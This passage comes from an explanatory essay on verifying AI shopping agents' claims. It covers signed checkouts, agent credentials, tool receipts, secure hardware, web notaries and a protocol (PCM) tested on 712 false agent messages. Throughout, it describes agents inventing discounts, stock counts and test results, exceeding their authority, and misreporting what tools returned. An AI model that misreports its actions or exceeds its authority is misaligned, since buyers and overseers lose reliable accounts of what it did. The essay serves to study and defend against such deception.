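If the language model can send any text to the signing software, the invented discount becomes a binding one. The seller must supply 40 laptops at $40 below its floor, a shortfall of $1,600, or refuse and face a buyer who can prove the promise. (A court might release a seller from an obvious pricing error, but $480 for a refurbished laptop doesn't look like one.)

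The seller can instead require its pricing system to approve the terms before anything is signed. The agent can still write "$480" in the conversation, but the pricing system rejects that figure because it is below the floor. The buyer receives either no signed offer or one at $520. The seller may lose the sale, and both sides have wasted some time.

Under both arrangements, a buyer who waits for the signature avoids paying for the agent's error. A buyer who relies on the conversation instead might turn down another supplier's laptops at $500. If the seller then insists on $520, this buyer pays $20 more for each of 40 machines, or $800 in total. Waiting for a signature moves the loss to the seller, who either gives an unwanted discount or misses a sale. This seems right, because the seller knows its own floor, chose the agent and controls the key. AP2 follows the same principle. According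 to Mehrotra, accountability under AP2 rests with real-world parties such as the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not with the agent.

A seller who has to honour whatever its agent signs also has a strong reason to install the pricing check. When a buyer refuses to rely on unsigned prices, part of the benefit comes from encouraging the seller to install this check. The buyer doesn't need to inspect the check or even know that it exists.

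The approving system can catch only the errors in an offer that it can check against its own data. A pricing system without access to stock records will approve $480 for laptops that left the warehouse yesterday. A system that has both price and stock data still can't catch a false battery figure in the item description unless it also has the test logs.

It also gives buyers little protection against a dishonest principal. If the firm wants to mislead buyers about the batteries, it can tell its software to approve the false figure. The signed price is more reliable because it binds the firm to $480 whether or not the firm is honest.

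AP2 gives more guidance on this for buyers than for sellers. Its documentation suggests that ordinary code should examine each closed mandate before signing it with the shopping agent's key. Merchants are responsible for the integrity of their stock, prices and discounts, and must do their validation and processing in ordinary code. But a merchant may put a language model in front of its sales system, and AP2 doesn't specify what the code has to confirm before it signs a checkout. A buyer can therefore conclude from a valid signature that the seller is accountable for the terms, but not that a pricing system approved them.

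Some products don't let the agent change the terms. Cashfree, an Indian payments company, has built a checkout where the customer's agent can read the order amount and the merchant's name but can't change the order, according to CiOL's *Cashfree Brings WebMCP To Checkout As AI Agent Payments Go Live*. The customer then approves the payment in person. The agent can still misdescribe the order to the customer.

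### What the other schemes sign

AP2 works inside a broader commerce protocol that handles catalogues, carts and orders. It was designed mainly to fit Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates* extension, the checkout mandate must contain the full checkout, including the merchant's signature. The buyer's side signs all of this, so a single document shows that both sides agreed to the same terms.

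Other schemes concentrate on what the buyer authorised:

- **Verifiable Intent**, from Mastercard and Google, creates a tamper-resistant record of what a consumer told an agent to do, which merchants and card issuers can consult in a dispute, as The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* explains. Each party sees only the parts it needs. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates a user's consent, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it.
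- **Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol** is mainly about recognition. The agent signs its requests to a merchant's website, so that the merchant can distinguish it from an anonymous bot.
- **The Agentic Commerce Protocol**, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises how an agent creates, retrieves, updates, completes and cancels a checkout, according to *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026), a paper on online fashion shopping. The paper points out that neither this protocol nor AP2 specifies whether the product on offer matches what arrives.
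- **Intent Intelligence**, from American Express, records the customer's instructions and spending limit before the purchase, and gives the agent a payment credential tied to them. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that it had no live integrations when it was published in October.

These schemes mostly help merchants and banks check the buyer's agent. Without this check, a merchant that ships 40 laptops to a buyer whose agent had no authority may not get paid. But the schemes do little for a buyer who doubts the seller's claims. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) points out that mechanisms such as Verifiable Intent authenticate parties or tie documents together without inspecting what the merchant has written.

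American Express plans to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, but warns that claims may not be available where the customer asked for something "best" or "really nice". A computer can check whether a $480 laptop is within a $500 limit, but it has no comparable way to decide whether the laptop is really nice, even if the customer signed the instruction.

Buyers and sellers will probably have to deal with several of these schemes at once. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single protocol to win. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework is meant to let the parties to a payment see what the consumer authorised.

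### How much of this is in use?

Agents already make real payments through the card networks, but the published evidence is mostly pilots and individual transactions. During Mastercard's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, its chief executive said the market was in its "early days". The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that volumes were rising every week but not yet significant overall.

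The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a purchase using Verifiable Intent in which an agent bought a cup of coffee on instructions the consumer had given in advance. The purchase left a record of what the consumer had authorised. In a separate pilot in Singapore, an agent bought digital services within limits set by a business. This is closer to the laptop purchase, but the limits again applied to the buyer's agent and not to anything the seller claimed.

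Visa (2026) reports larger numbers for its Agentic Ready programme, with more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets and over 140 participants on the merchant side. These organisations have joined a testing programme, so the figures don't measure how many purchases agents make. Some participants have already used agents to make payments. The payments company Worldline completed live purchases by agents in several European countries in the summer of 2026, and agents in a pilot by Visa and Billtrust paid approved invoices through suppliers' portals, according to The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance*.

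There is less evidence that AP2 itself is in live use. Its documentation provides sample agents that shop with simulated payment providers, and describes software kits still in preparation. So there is little experience yet of how often merchants' signed checkouts contain mistakes, or of how a card network would treat a signed checkout that a language model produced without approval.

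## What can a credential from a third party prove?

The buyer needs someone other than the seller's agent to vouch that the batteries hold 90% of their capacity and that the signing key belongs to the firm, because a signed offer shows neither. A verifiable credential is an issuer's signed statement in a form that software can check, which its holder presents to a verifier. Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* reports that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has adopted version 2.0 of the data model. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) counts credentials among the infrastructure that markets of AI agents will need.

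### From request to check

AgentDID is a design that lets agents identify themselves to each other without a central provider. Each agent has a decentralised identifier (DID), a lasting name that anyone can look up on a blockchain to find the agent's current public key. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, divide the life of a credential into four operations:

1. Request: the agent lists the claims it wants certified and signs the list with its private key.
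2. Issue: the issuer checks the claims and signs the ones it accepts.
3. Present: the verifier sends a nonce, which is a random number for one-time use. The agent signs its credential together with the nonce.
4. Verify: the verifier checks the issuer's signature and confirms that nobody has altered the claims.

The nonce stops an impostor from replaying an earlier presentation, because the recording would contain the old number. Around the fourth step, the verifier also looks up the agent's public key and uses it to check the agent's signature. It then confirms that the issuer is on the verifier's own list of trusted issuers, that the credential describes this agent, and that the credential has not expired.

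A buyer also needs to check that the issuer hasn't revoked the credential, meaning withdrawn it before it expires, since a firm may dismiss an agent halfway through a month-long credential. Xu and colleagues don't describe such a check, but *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (2026) includes code for a registry that performs one. An agent passes only if its record is active and unexpired and its issuer is still authorised, so removing a bad issuer from the list of authorised issuers disables every credential it has issued.

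The checks are fast and cheap. In tests of AgentDID, registering an identifier took about 15 seconds and would have cost an estimated $0.88. Authenticating an agent took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. These delays hardly matter for a $19,200 order. But the figures exclude the issuer's work, such as testing 40 batteries, which costs far more than checking a signature.

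### May this agent sell for the firm?

A credential for an agent's authority naturally comes from the firm itself, because only the firm can give an agent permission to act for it. The firm signs a credential that contains the agent's public key and sets out what the agent may sell, at what prices and until when. The buyer needs a second credential, from a company registry or a similar body, to show that the firm's key belongs to the firm. An impostor can copy both credentials but can't sign the buyer's nonce, because it doesn't have the agent's private key. An agent that has made up its authority has no credential signed by the firm.

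Such a credential can also help counterparties spot agents that exceed their authority, like those that offered unapproved favours in Taraz and colleagues' simulated company. If a credential had listed the permitted concessions, the other side could have seen which offers to ignore.

However, the credential proves only that the firm gave permission, which may no longer stand. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT, describes a protocol built around this distinction. It keeps an unchanging record of each grant and checks the firm's current rules each time the agent tries to use the grant. In the paper's example, a finance director lets a purchasing agent pay approved suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. When two requests for $4,000 payments arrive together and only $5,000 of the monthly allowance remains, the protocol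 reserves money for one and refuses the other, though either would be acceptable alone.

A credential cannot show how much of a monthly limit an agent has already used. Suppose the laptop seller's agent may sell up to $25,000 of goods a month, and it agrees the $19,200 deal with two buyers on the same afternoon. Each buyer sees a genuine credential with a high enough limit, yet the agent has committed the firm to $38,400. To find this out, a buyer would have to ask the firm or a service that tracks the agent's sales.

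An agent may also pass some of its authority to other agents. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes digital tokens whose permissions can only shrink with each handover. An agent authorized only to arrange delivery therefore couldn't gain the power to change the price.

### Are these the laptops on the certificate?

Suppose an independent refurbisher has tested 40 laptops and signed a certificate that their batteries hold more than 90% of their original capacity. The seller's agent presents the certificate, which has a valid signature and has not expired or been revoked. If it identifies the laptops only as "40 refurbished laptops" of a certain model, the seller can still ship 40 others of that model whose batteries hold 78%. The certificate is genuine and accurate, but it describes different goods, and the buyer overpays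 by $2,000 as before.

In AgentDID, an agent proves that a credential is about itself by signing a nonce with its key. Most goods have no key, so their certificate has to list serial numbers instead. The seller should repeat these numbers in the signed checkout, which commits it to supplying those machines. Software can then compare the two lists before the buyer pays and catch a certificate for other machines, whether the seller attached it by mistake or to deceive.

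Someone then has to compare the serial numbers on the certificate with those on the laptops that arrive. If the seller has sent different machines, the mismatch is much easier to prove than a low battery reading, which the seller might blame on the buyer's charger. The certificate should also list the batteries' serial numbers, since a seller could swap the batteries after the test.

### Identity, authority, capability and quality

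A genuine credential may not prove what the buyer needs to know. An agent's identity (which agent it is and who runs it), its authority (what it may agree to for its principal), its capability (what it can do) and the quality of the goods are separate matters. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also separates identity and authority from how reliably an agent works, and proposes a different document for reliability.

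AgentDID deals mostly with identity and capability. Its issuers check who created an agent and look for a watermark, a hidden pattern in the agent's text that reveals which model wrote it. They also try out the agent's tools and run standard tests. The example credential records a score of 0.785 on one such test, AgentBench. A laptop buyer could infer from this score that the agent is fairly competent, but could not use it to check what the agent says about the batteries.

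*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a searchable index of agents called NANDA. Each entry leads to a signed file of "AgentFacts", which describes the agent's skills, performance and certifications. These files are meant to replace descriptions that agents write about themselves, which dishonest agents can exploit. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security firm Trustwave in which a malicious agent could win most of the available tasks by misdescribing its abilities, without faking its identity.

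*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of legal entity, the A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. A public registry would list each A-corp's owner, its public keys, and the commitments each key may authorize, such as contracts worth up to $10,000. An offer above that limit would fail a check against the registry. The law would treat anything signed with an A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp couldn't later claim that an agent had exceeded its role.

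| Proposal | Identity | Authority | Capability | Quality of goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDID | Identifier and creator | Mentions permissions, with no procedure for checking them | Tool tests and benchmark scores | Not covered |
| AgentFacts | Identifier and provider | Not covered | Signed skills, performance and audits | Not covered |
| Provable Authority | Person, firm and agent | Current limits, checked for each transaction | Lists the tools an agent may use | Not its purpose |
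| A-corp registry | Legal entity and its owner | Limits attached to each key | Not covered | Not covered |

The A-corp registry would give a buyer the clearest evidence of authority, but it would need new laws. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption would be enough, partly because some businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They would require businesses to check agents' credentials, and they suggest that businesses that don't could share liability.

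None of the four proposals is designed to certify goods. The UN Transparency Protocol (UNTP) comes closer because, according to the company Pyx, it uses verifiable credentials for product passports, supply-chain events and certificates that a product meets a standard. The refurbisher's certificate could take a similar form, provided the buyer had reason to trust the refurbisher.

### What the buyer gets to see

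A credential can reveal too much. If the seller's agent shows that its firm lets it sell at $520 or above, the buyer has no reason to offer more than $520. If a buyer's agent shows a $20,000 limit for 40 laptops, the seller knows it can ask for $500 each.

Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential reveal some of its claims and hide the rest. In one common method, the issuer adds a random value to each claim, hashes each result and signs the list of digests. The holder then gives the verifier the claims it wants to reveal, with their random values, and the verifier recomputes their digests and checks them against the signed list. Without the random values, a buyer could discover a seller's hidden minimum price by hashing every plausible price until one matched a digest on the list.

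A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. The seller's agent could use one to prove that its offer is no lower than its floor without revealing the floor. If the floor is $520, the agent couldn't produce a proof for an offer of $480, so the buyer would know not to rely on that offer. But a buyer could work out the floor by proposing lower and lower prices and asking for a proof each time, so the seller's agent should provide proofs only for offers it is ready to sign.

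The other proposals limit disclosure in simpler ways. Blackburn and colleagues would tell the other side the decision, such as a hold for manual review, but not the confidential reasons for it. Arbel and colleagues' scheme would show the buyer which A-corp it was dealing with, but would normally hide the human owner's name unless investigators needed it.

Credentials can also make it easier to track a firm across its deals. Sporny and colleagues warn that machine-readable credentials could worsen the privacy problems that come from collecting and linking digital data. If a purchasing agent shows every supplier the same identifier, the suppliers can combine their records of what it buys. Asking the issuer whether a particular credential has been revoked can also reveal who is about to deal with whom. The W3C's Bitstring Status List avoids this by publishing the status of many credentials in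 one file. The buyer downloads the whole file, so the issuer can't tell which credential the buyer is checking.

Hiding claims can also help a seller mislead. It could reveal that the batteries tested above 90% but withhold the test date. The buyer should decide in advance which details it needs, including at least the serial numbers and the test date, and treat a certificate without them as incomplete.

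### Why trust the issuer?

The main objection to credentials is that they only change whom the buyer has to trust about the batteries, from the seller's agent to the refurbisher. Technical designs tend to assume that the issuer is reliable. Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker has a negligible chance of passing AgentDID's checks with a forged identity, but they assume that issuers do their job correctly. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge the problem more openly, listing wrong source data and a break-in at ChainIT's own issuing systems among the remaining risks.

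Issuers can make false claims for the same reasons as agents. A careless refurbisher might copy the seller's battery log without testing any laptops, or let a language model fill in the certificate. Another might certify that the batteries hold 90%, knowing that they hold 78%, to keep the seller's business. The certificate still helps the buyer if the refurbisher is less tempted to lie than the seller, but that is uncertain when the seller is paying for it.

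The buyer gains much less when the seller issues its own certificate. AgentFacts permits self-certification, and Raskar and colleagues give the example of a translation agent whose provider, Salesforce, also issued its certificate. A firm is the right issuer for a claim about who may act for it, but its certificate of how good its own product is would be little better than a self-report.

The usual remedy is for buyers to accept only issuers on a list, as both AgentDID and AgentFacts allow. Somebody has to compile the list, though, and a strict one shuts out competent newcomers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that no issuer is widely trusted even for agents' identities. Websites can get certificates automatically from a free service called Let's Encrypt, but the paper finds that no single party has the standing or funding to do the same for agents. Most product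 claims are probably harder to certify, because Let's Encrypt can check over the internet that someone controls a website, while someone has to handle a laptop to test its battery. A buyer's agent would also need different lists of graders for laptops, snowboards and folding bikes.

Raskar and colleagues suggest that a client might also require at least two independent audits. Suppose each auditor wrongly passes one bad batch in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will pass only one bad batch in a hundred. But if both rely on the same log from the seller, the second audit adds almost nothing. A seller who chooses which audits to show could also commission five and present the best two. It is safer for the buyer to choose the auditors, but testing the laptops twice still costs extra.

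Making the issuer liable would address both carelessness and dishonesty. The refurbisher could offer the same $50 refund per laptop that a seller might promise, and would owe it if the figure was wrong for any reason. It would presumably charge more for such a certificate or certify less. Without an explicit promise, the buyer's rights depend on contracts and local law. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol's records alone don't determine who is liable.

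A credential can outlive the facts it describes, even if its issuer is honest and careful. Suppose the firm dismisses its sales agent at noon, but the agent's credential is valid until the end of the month. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that there is no reliable way to tell everyone about a revocation unless a central provider stays in contact with all of them. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* leaves token revocation as an open question.

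One answer is to let credentials expire quickly. Raskar and colleagues propose lifetimes of under five minutes, although the certificate in their own example lasts a year. A five-minute lifetime would mean issuing at least 288 credentials a day to an agent that works around the clock, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes frequent reissuing as a poor fit for such agents. As a compromise, Blackburn and colleagues suggest accepting a recent copy of the credential's status for low-risk deals and requiring a live check for high-risk ones. A buyer who relies on a copy accepts the risk that the firm has withdrawn the agent's authority since the copy was made.

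Short lifetimes work well for credentials that prove an agent's authority, because the firm knows when it has dismissed an agent and can stop issuing them. They help much less with a certificate of battery condition. The refurbisher no longer has the laptops, so reissuing the certificate every day would only put a new signature on the old test result. The buyer should check the test date rather than the expiry date and, if the test is too old, pay for a new one or measure the batteries on delivery.

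## How can an agent prove what a tool returned or what happened?

A certificate works for a fact that somebody established before the negotiation, such as a battery test result. The claim that this morning's stock check showed 40 units is harder to support, because nobody issues certificates for database queries. The buyer has only the agent's word that it ran the check. The seller needs an attested tool output, which is a tool result accompanied by evidence from someone other than the agent that the tool returned it.

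That evidence could come from the software that runs the agent, a secure chip, a notary who takes part in the web connection, the service that answered the query, or an independent program that ran the tool. Most of these sources can expose an agent that invented the figure of 40, but fewer can expose a seller that wants buyers to believe the false figure.

### The agent's own runtime

A language model doesn't run tools itself. It writes a request, and the surrounding software, called the runtime, makes the call and passes back the result. The runtime therefore has the correct result even if the model misreports it. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, builds on this with a system called NabaOS, which works in five steps:

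1. The runtime makes the call and writes a receipt. This contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, key facts such as names and prices, and the time.
2. The runtime adds a keyed hash, which is a digest computed from the text together with a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened.
3. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's number. It writes its answer and tags each factual claim with its basis, such as direct tool output, an inference or an outside source.
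4. A checking program compares the claims with the receipts. If the receipt records 30 units and the answer gives 40, the program flags the claim.
5. The user sees the answer with labels showing how well the receipts support it.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 constructed exchanges in four languages, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. NabaOS detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts, and 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six equally common types of error average 87%. Because the errors were artificial, real agents' errors could be easier or harder to catch.

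The design assumes a model that makes mistakes but cooperates. Between 85% and 92% of responses included the requested tags, depending on the model, and NabaOS treats untagged responses as unsupported. Basu acknowledges that a systematically dishonest model could label its guesses as tool output. NabaOS would still catch invented calls and wrong counts, because those checks don't need the tags. But the receipts can't help if the tool itself returned wrong data. If the stock system lists 40 laptops but the shelves hold 30, the receipt for 40 is still valid.

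A buyer needs the secret key to check a keyed hash, and anyone who has that key can also forge receipts. A digital signature would let anyone check the receipts, but the seller would still control the runtime that signs them. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) raises this objection to NabaOS, arguing that its receipts offer no defence if the operator, the party that runs the agent, is compromised.

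NabaOS is therefore a control for the party whose agent is speaking. A seller can use it to catch its agent's errors before they reach anyone else. Buyers would then receive fewer made-up stock figures, but they would have no evidence that any particular figure was true.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs there. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the running program. A buyer who trusts the hardware's manufacturer and design could then rely on a program on the seller's machine without trusting the seller.

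In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) consider two ways to use a trusted execution environment (TEE). The agent's operator can run a model or tool inside the TEE, which takes up to about 1.3 times as long as running it normally. Or the TEE can act as a proxy that passes the agent's requests to an outside server and attests to what each side sent. The proxy added roughly 1–20% to the time of calls to commercial language models, and the servers needed no changes. But the proxy handles everything in plain text, including passwords, so the researchers recommend it mainly for public data such as market prices.

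Grigor and colleagues warn that TEEs remain vulnerable to attacks that extract their keys. Someone with the signing key could falsely attest that a program ran. Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signals such as timing, can also expose the data inside. If the hardware is in the seller's office, the seller has the easiest access to it and may also have the most to gain from breaking it, so a buyer would probably be safer if an unconnected firm hosted it.

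If the hardware proves only that a particular, unaltered model wrote a claim, the claim can still be false. The model may write "the batteries tested above 90%" when they hold 78%, either because it had no test log and made up the figure or because the seller instructed it to give that figure.

Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's computation have the same limitation. They can show mathematically, without special hardware, that a given model produced a given output, but Basu points out that a correctly computed output can still be a hallucination. They are also extremely slow. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds per unit of output for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a million times smaller than a modern language model.

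A buyer could still use such proofs to confirm which model it is dealing with, but to verify the stock check, it needs evidence of what the tool returned.

### A notary on the web connection

Agents reach many of their tools over web connections encrypted with a protocol called TLS. An agent can't normally prove to a third party what a server sent it over such a connection. The agent's side and the server share session keys, so the agent's side could have made up the transcript.

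A web proof solves this by bringing in a notary. Grigor and colleagues use it in their VET framework, whose name stands for "verifiable execution traces". They want outsiders to be able to check an agent's output even if the firm hosting the agent is dishonest, and they cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain. The proof works like this:

1. The agent's software and the notary open the connection to the server together. The cryptography ensures that neither can complete the session alone.
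2. The server answers as it would answer any other visitor. The agent's side can read the answer, but the notary can't.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, which fixes its contents in the way a digest does.
4. The agent sends the transcript to the buyer, hiding any parts it wants to keep private, such as a password.
5. The buyer's software checks the notary's signature and confirms which server took part.

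The researchers measured the delay by having an agent hold conversations with language models through each kind of connection. The table gives the average seconds per message.

| Model called | Direct | Through a TEE proxy | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 5.9 |

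Later messages took longer because the agent sent the whole conversation again each time, and the delay grows with the amount of data. A stock query is one short exchange, so its delay should be closer to that of a first message. Size may be more of a problem, because the public notary in the tests allowed at most 4 kilobytes sent and 16 kilobytes received per session, and a full inventory report might not fit.

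Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that combines both methods. It fetches public market data through a TEE proxy and uses web proofs for its language model calls, which contain secrets. An authenticated trading decision took 5.8 seconds with web proofs and 4.2 seconds with the proxy, delays that would not matter in a $19,200 laptop order.

The buyer has to trust the notary not to help the seller. A seller that obtained the notary's signing key could forge any transcript, so the buyer should choose the notary or accept only notaries it already knows. Several independent organisations could also share the role, or the notary could run inside a TEE, which added about 12% to the total time in the tests.

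The value of a web proof also depends on who runs the server. Suppose the laptops are in another firm's warehouse, and the seller's agent checks stock on the warehouse's website. A web proof would show that the warehouse's server returned "40 units". It would expose an agent that had invented the number or a seller that had inflated it, and the warehouse would not have to do anything. But if the seller keeps its stock records on its own server, the proof shows only that this server returned 40, and a dishonest seller can make it return any number.

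Web proofs might provide some evidence for the rival bid. If another buyer made the $500 offer through a marketplace, the seller could prove that the marketplace's page displayed it, without the other buyer's help. The proof wouldn't show that the offer was sincere, since the seller could have asked a friend to make it.

### Going back to the source

A buyer that can query the source directly may not need a notary. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard format for claims that a recipient can recheck. The agent labels each claim as a measurement, an inference, an analogy or a citation, and attaches the details needed to check it. For a measurement, these are the value, unit, method and uncertainty, and the address of the source record.

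The recipient's software fetches the record, compares it with the claim, and marks the claim as verified, rejected or unverifiable. It can check measurements and citations mechanically, without a language model. Checking an inference or an analogy may need one, and the result could then vary between runs.

If ten laptops have sold since the morning, a buyer's agent that fetches the stock record finds 30 and rejects the seller's agent's claim of 40. The rejection doesn't show that the seller's agent lied, because the morning's check may have returned 40. But the buyer now knows how many laptops are in stock, which is what it most needs to know.

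Kadaboina acknowledges that the protocol doesn't prevent a claimant from fabricating the contents of a source it controls. The seller's own stock page is such a source. Many sellers would also be reluctant to let every potential customer query their inventory. Kadaboina exhaustively checked small formal models of the protocol, covering 38,563 states, and found no violation of its rules. This suggests that the rules are consistent, but it doesn't measure how many false claims they would catch.

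### The service that was called

The warehouse could also sign its own answers. Figuera designs a protocol called Sello for this, on the principle that a record is more credible if its author was present at the event but is independent of the party the record describes. When an agent calls a service that supports Sello, the service writes a receipt recording the kind of action it performed, when, and whether it succeeded, along with hashes of the request and the answer. It encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner, signs it, and publishes it in a public log from which entries can't be removed unnoticed. The owner later finds its agent's receipts, checks their signatures and decrypts their contents.

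Receipts require very little computation. Creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to a public log. A receipt takes up less than half a kilobyte.

However, Sello is meant to help owners audit their own agents, so the warehouse would encrypt the receipt for the laptop seller and the buyer couldn't read it. A version for trade would need to encrypt receipts for the buyer or leave them unencrypted. The buyer would also need a copy of the warehouse's answer, because the receipt contains only a hash of that answer.

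Figuera acknowledges other limitations. An agent that never calls a service leaves no receipt, and a service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a false one. The log could return ten receipts when there are twenty, and each of the ten would still pass every check. The main obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A warehouse might be more willing if its customers found that signed stock figures helped them sell, but some service would have to start issuing receipts first.

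### Proof-Carrying Messages

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, combines several of these ideas in a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages, published in October 2026. It is designed for messages between agents, such as those sent through Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which carries an agent's claims but gives the recipient no independent way to check them. Under PCM, an agent attaches to each claim records that it could not have written itself. The process has four steps:

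1. The agent asks to use a tool. A separate service, the attesting signer, decides whether to allow the call and records its decision in a log that the agent can't write to.
2. An independent executor runs the tool and reports the result directly to the signer. If the agent runs the tool itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
3. The agent writes its message and attaches the relevant log records. The signer signs the message on behalf of that agent and no other, and the agent never holds a signing key.
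4. The receiving agent's software checks the signature, confirms that the records are in the log, and compares each claim with the records attached to it. It can do this offline, using keys it has already decided to trust.

The log is a Merkle tree. The signer's software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one digest covers the whole log. Changing any record would change that digest. The sender can show that one record belongs to a log of a million by supplying only about 20 hashes.

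Each claim then receives one of three verdicts. A claim is proven if a record from someone other than the agent shows exactly what the agent claimed. It is unproven if it has no evidence beyond the agent's own report, or if the records show less than the agent claimed, for example that it tried to reach a server when it claimed to have connected. A claim fails if it is malformed, if its evidence doesn't pass the checks, or if none of the attached records supports it. The receiving agent must reject a message with a failed claim and should treat an unproven claim as only the sender's word.

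Separating "unproven" from "failed" protects honest senders who lack evidence. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, PCM marked all 60 as unproven and rejected none.

Version 0.1 covers only four types of claim: that a software test passed, that a named person approved a request, that the agent reached a particular server, and that it wrote a particular file. It also checks permissions, which must start with a person's approval and can only become narrower as agents pass them on. A seller couldn't yet use it to prove a stock figure or a battery reading, because it doesn't define which records would prove such a claim, and the records currently show only whether a tool call succeeded, not the number the tool returned.

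### How PCM handled 712 false messages

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs of the software, in which programs ran tests, fetched web pages and wrote files, and people approved requests. Of these, 712 contained lies, which fell into 16 classes. Some misreported what had happened, for instance by presenting a failed test as a success. Others relied on altered or borrowed evidence, repeated old messages, exceeded a permission, or used wording that two programs would read differently. Ghosh labelled each message by what had actually happened, not by any verifier's verdict.

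PCM accepted 10 of the 712 lies. It rejected 626 and marked the other 76 as unproven. For comparison, Ghosh built models of what several existing protocols would let a recipient check:

| Checks by the recipient | Lies accepted (of 712) | Honest messages accepted (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 | 83 |
| Signed web requests with protection against repeats (RFC 9421) | 682 | 83 |
| Proof that the evidence is in a trusted log (SCITT) | 550 | 83 |
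| Verifiable Intent | 509 | 67 |
| AP2 | 504 | 67 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | 365 | 67 |
| PCM | 10 | 69 |

PCM also marked 12 of the honest messages as unproven and rejected two.

Even used together, the three protocols let through just over half of the lies. Ghosh attributes this to the lack of a rule tying each claim to records that someone other than the sender wrote. Without such a rule, a lying agent can cite a genuine log record that doesn't support its claim.

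The gap between AP2 and PCM mostly reflects what each was designed to do. AP2 shows whether a user authorised a purchase, and its model caught most of the lies about permissions and approvals. But 450 of the 712 lies were about tests, servers and files, which AP2 mandates don't cover. The figure of 504 understates how many lies AP2 would miss, because 63 lies failed its checks only because the test messages lacked certain data. Ghosh's best estimate of a faithful count is 553.

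Before the first run, Ghosh had set four hypotheses, each with a pass mark. Two of them failed:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| PCM accepts no lies | Failed: it accepted 10 |
| PCM proves at least 99% of honest claims that have independent evidence | Failed: it proved 76 of 78 (97.4%) |
| Every claim backed only by the agent's own report is unproven | Passed: all 72 were |
| Two separately written verifiers always agree | Passed: they agreed on all 926 messages |

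PCM failed to prove two honest claims, both about servers that the agent had reached but that returned "page not found". The log recorded those calls as errors, so PCM rejected the messages.

PCM may be less reliable than the low number of accepted lies suggests. In the first run, it accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh then fixed faults the run had revealed, such as accepting a person's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one, added 47 messages to test the fixes, and ran the benchmark again. The final result is good evidence that those faults are gone, but weaker evidence of how PCM would handle lies that someone else devised. The paper is also a preprint by the system's author, who chose the classes of lie himself and modelled the rival protocols from their specifications instead of running their software. No public timestamp shows that the design note with the four hypotheses existed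 before the results.

The checks use few computing resources. A message with one claim and its proof is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times its size without the proof, and takes around a millisecond to check. An honest sender may have to wait about a second for the log to cover its latest records. The greater burden is probably organisational, since someone has to operate the signer and the executor and route the agent's important tool calls through them.

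The kinds of deception PCM can expose also depend on who runs the signer and executor. Anyone who controls the signer's key can forge records, messages and permissions, and Ghosh describes the protocol as moving trust from the agent to the signer. If the laptop seller runs its own signer and executor, a PCM-style record could still expose an agent that invented the stock figure, or one that knew the real figure and misstated it, but not a firm that had decided to deceive its buyers. To detect deception by the firm, the buyer would need an independent company to run the signer and executor, or an answer that the warehouse itself had signed.

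### Evidence that has gone stale

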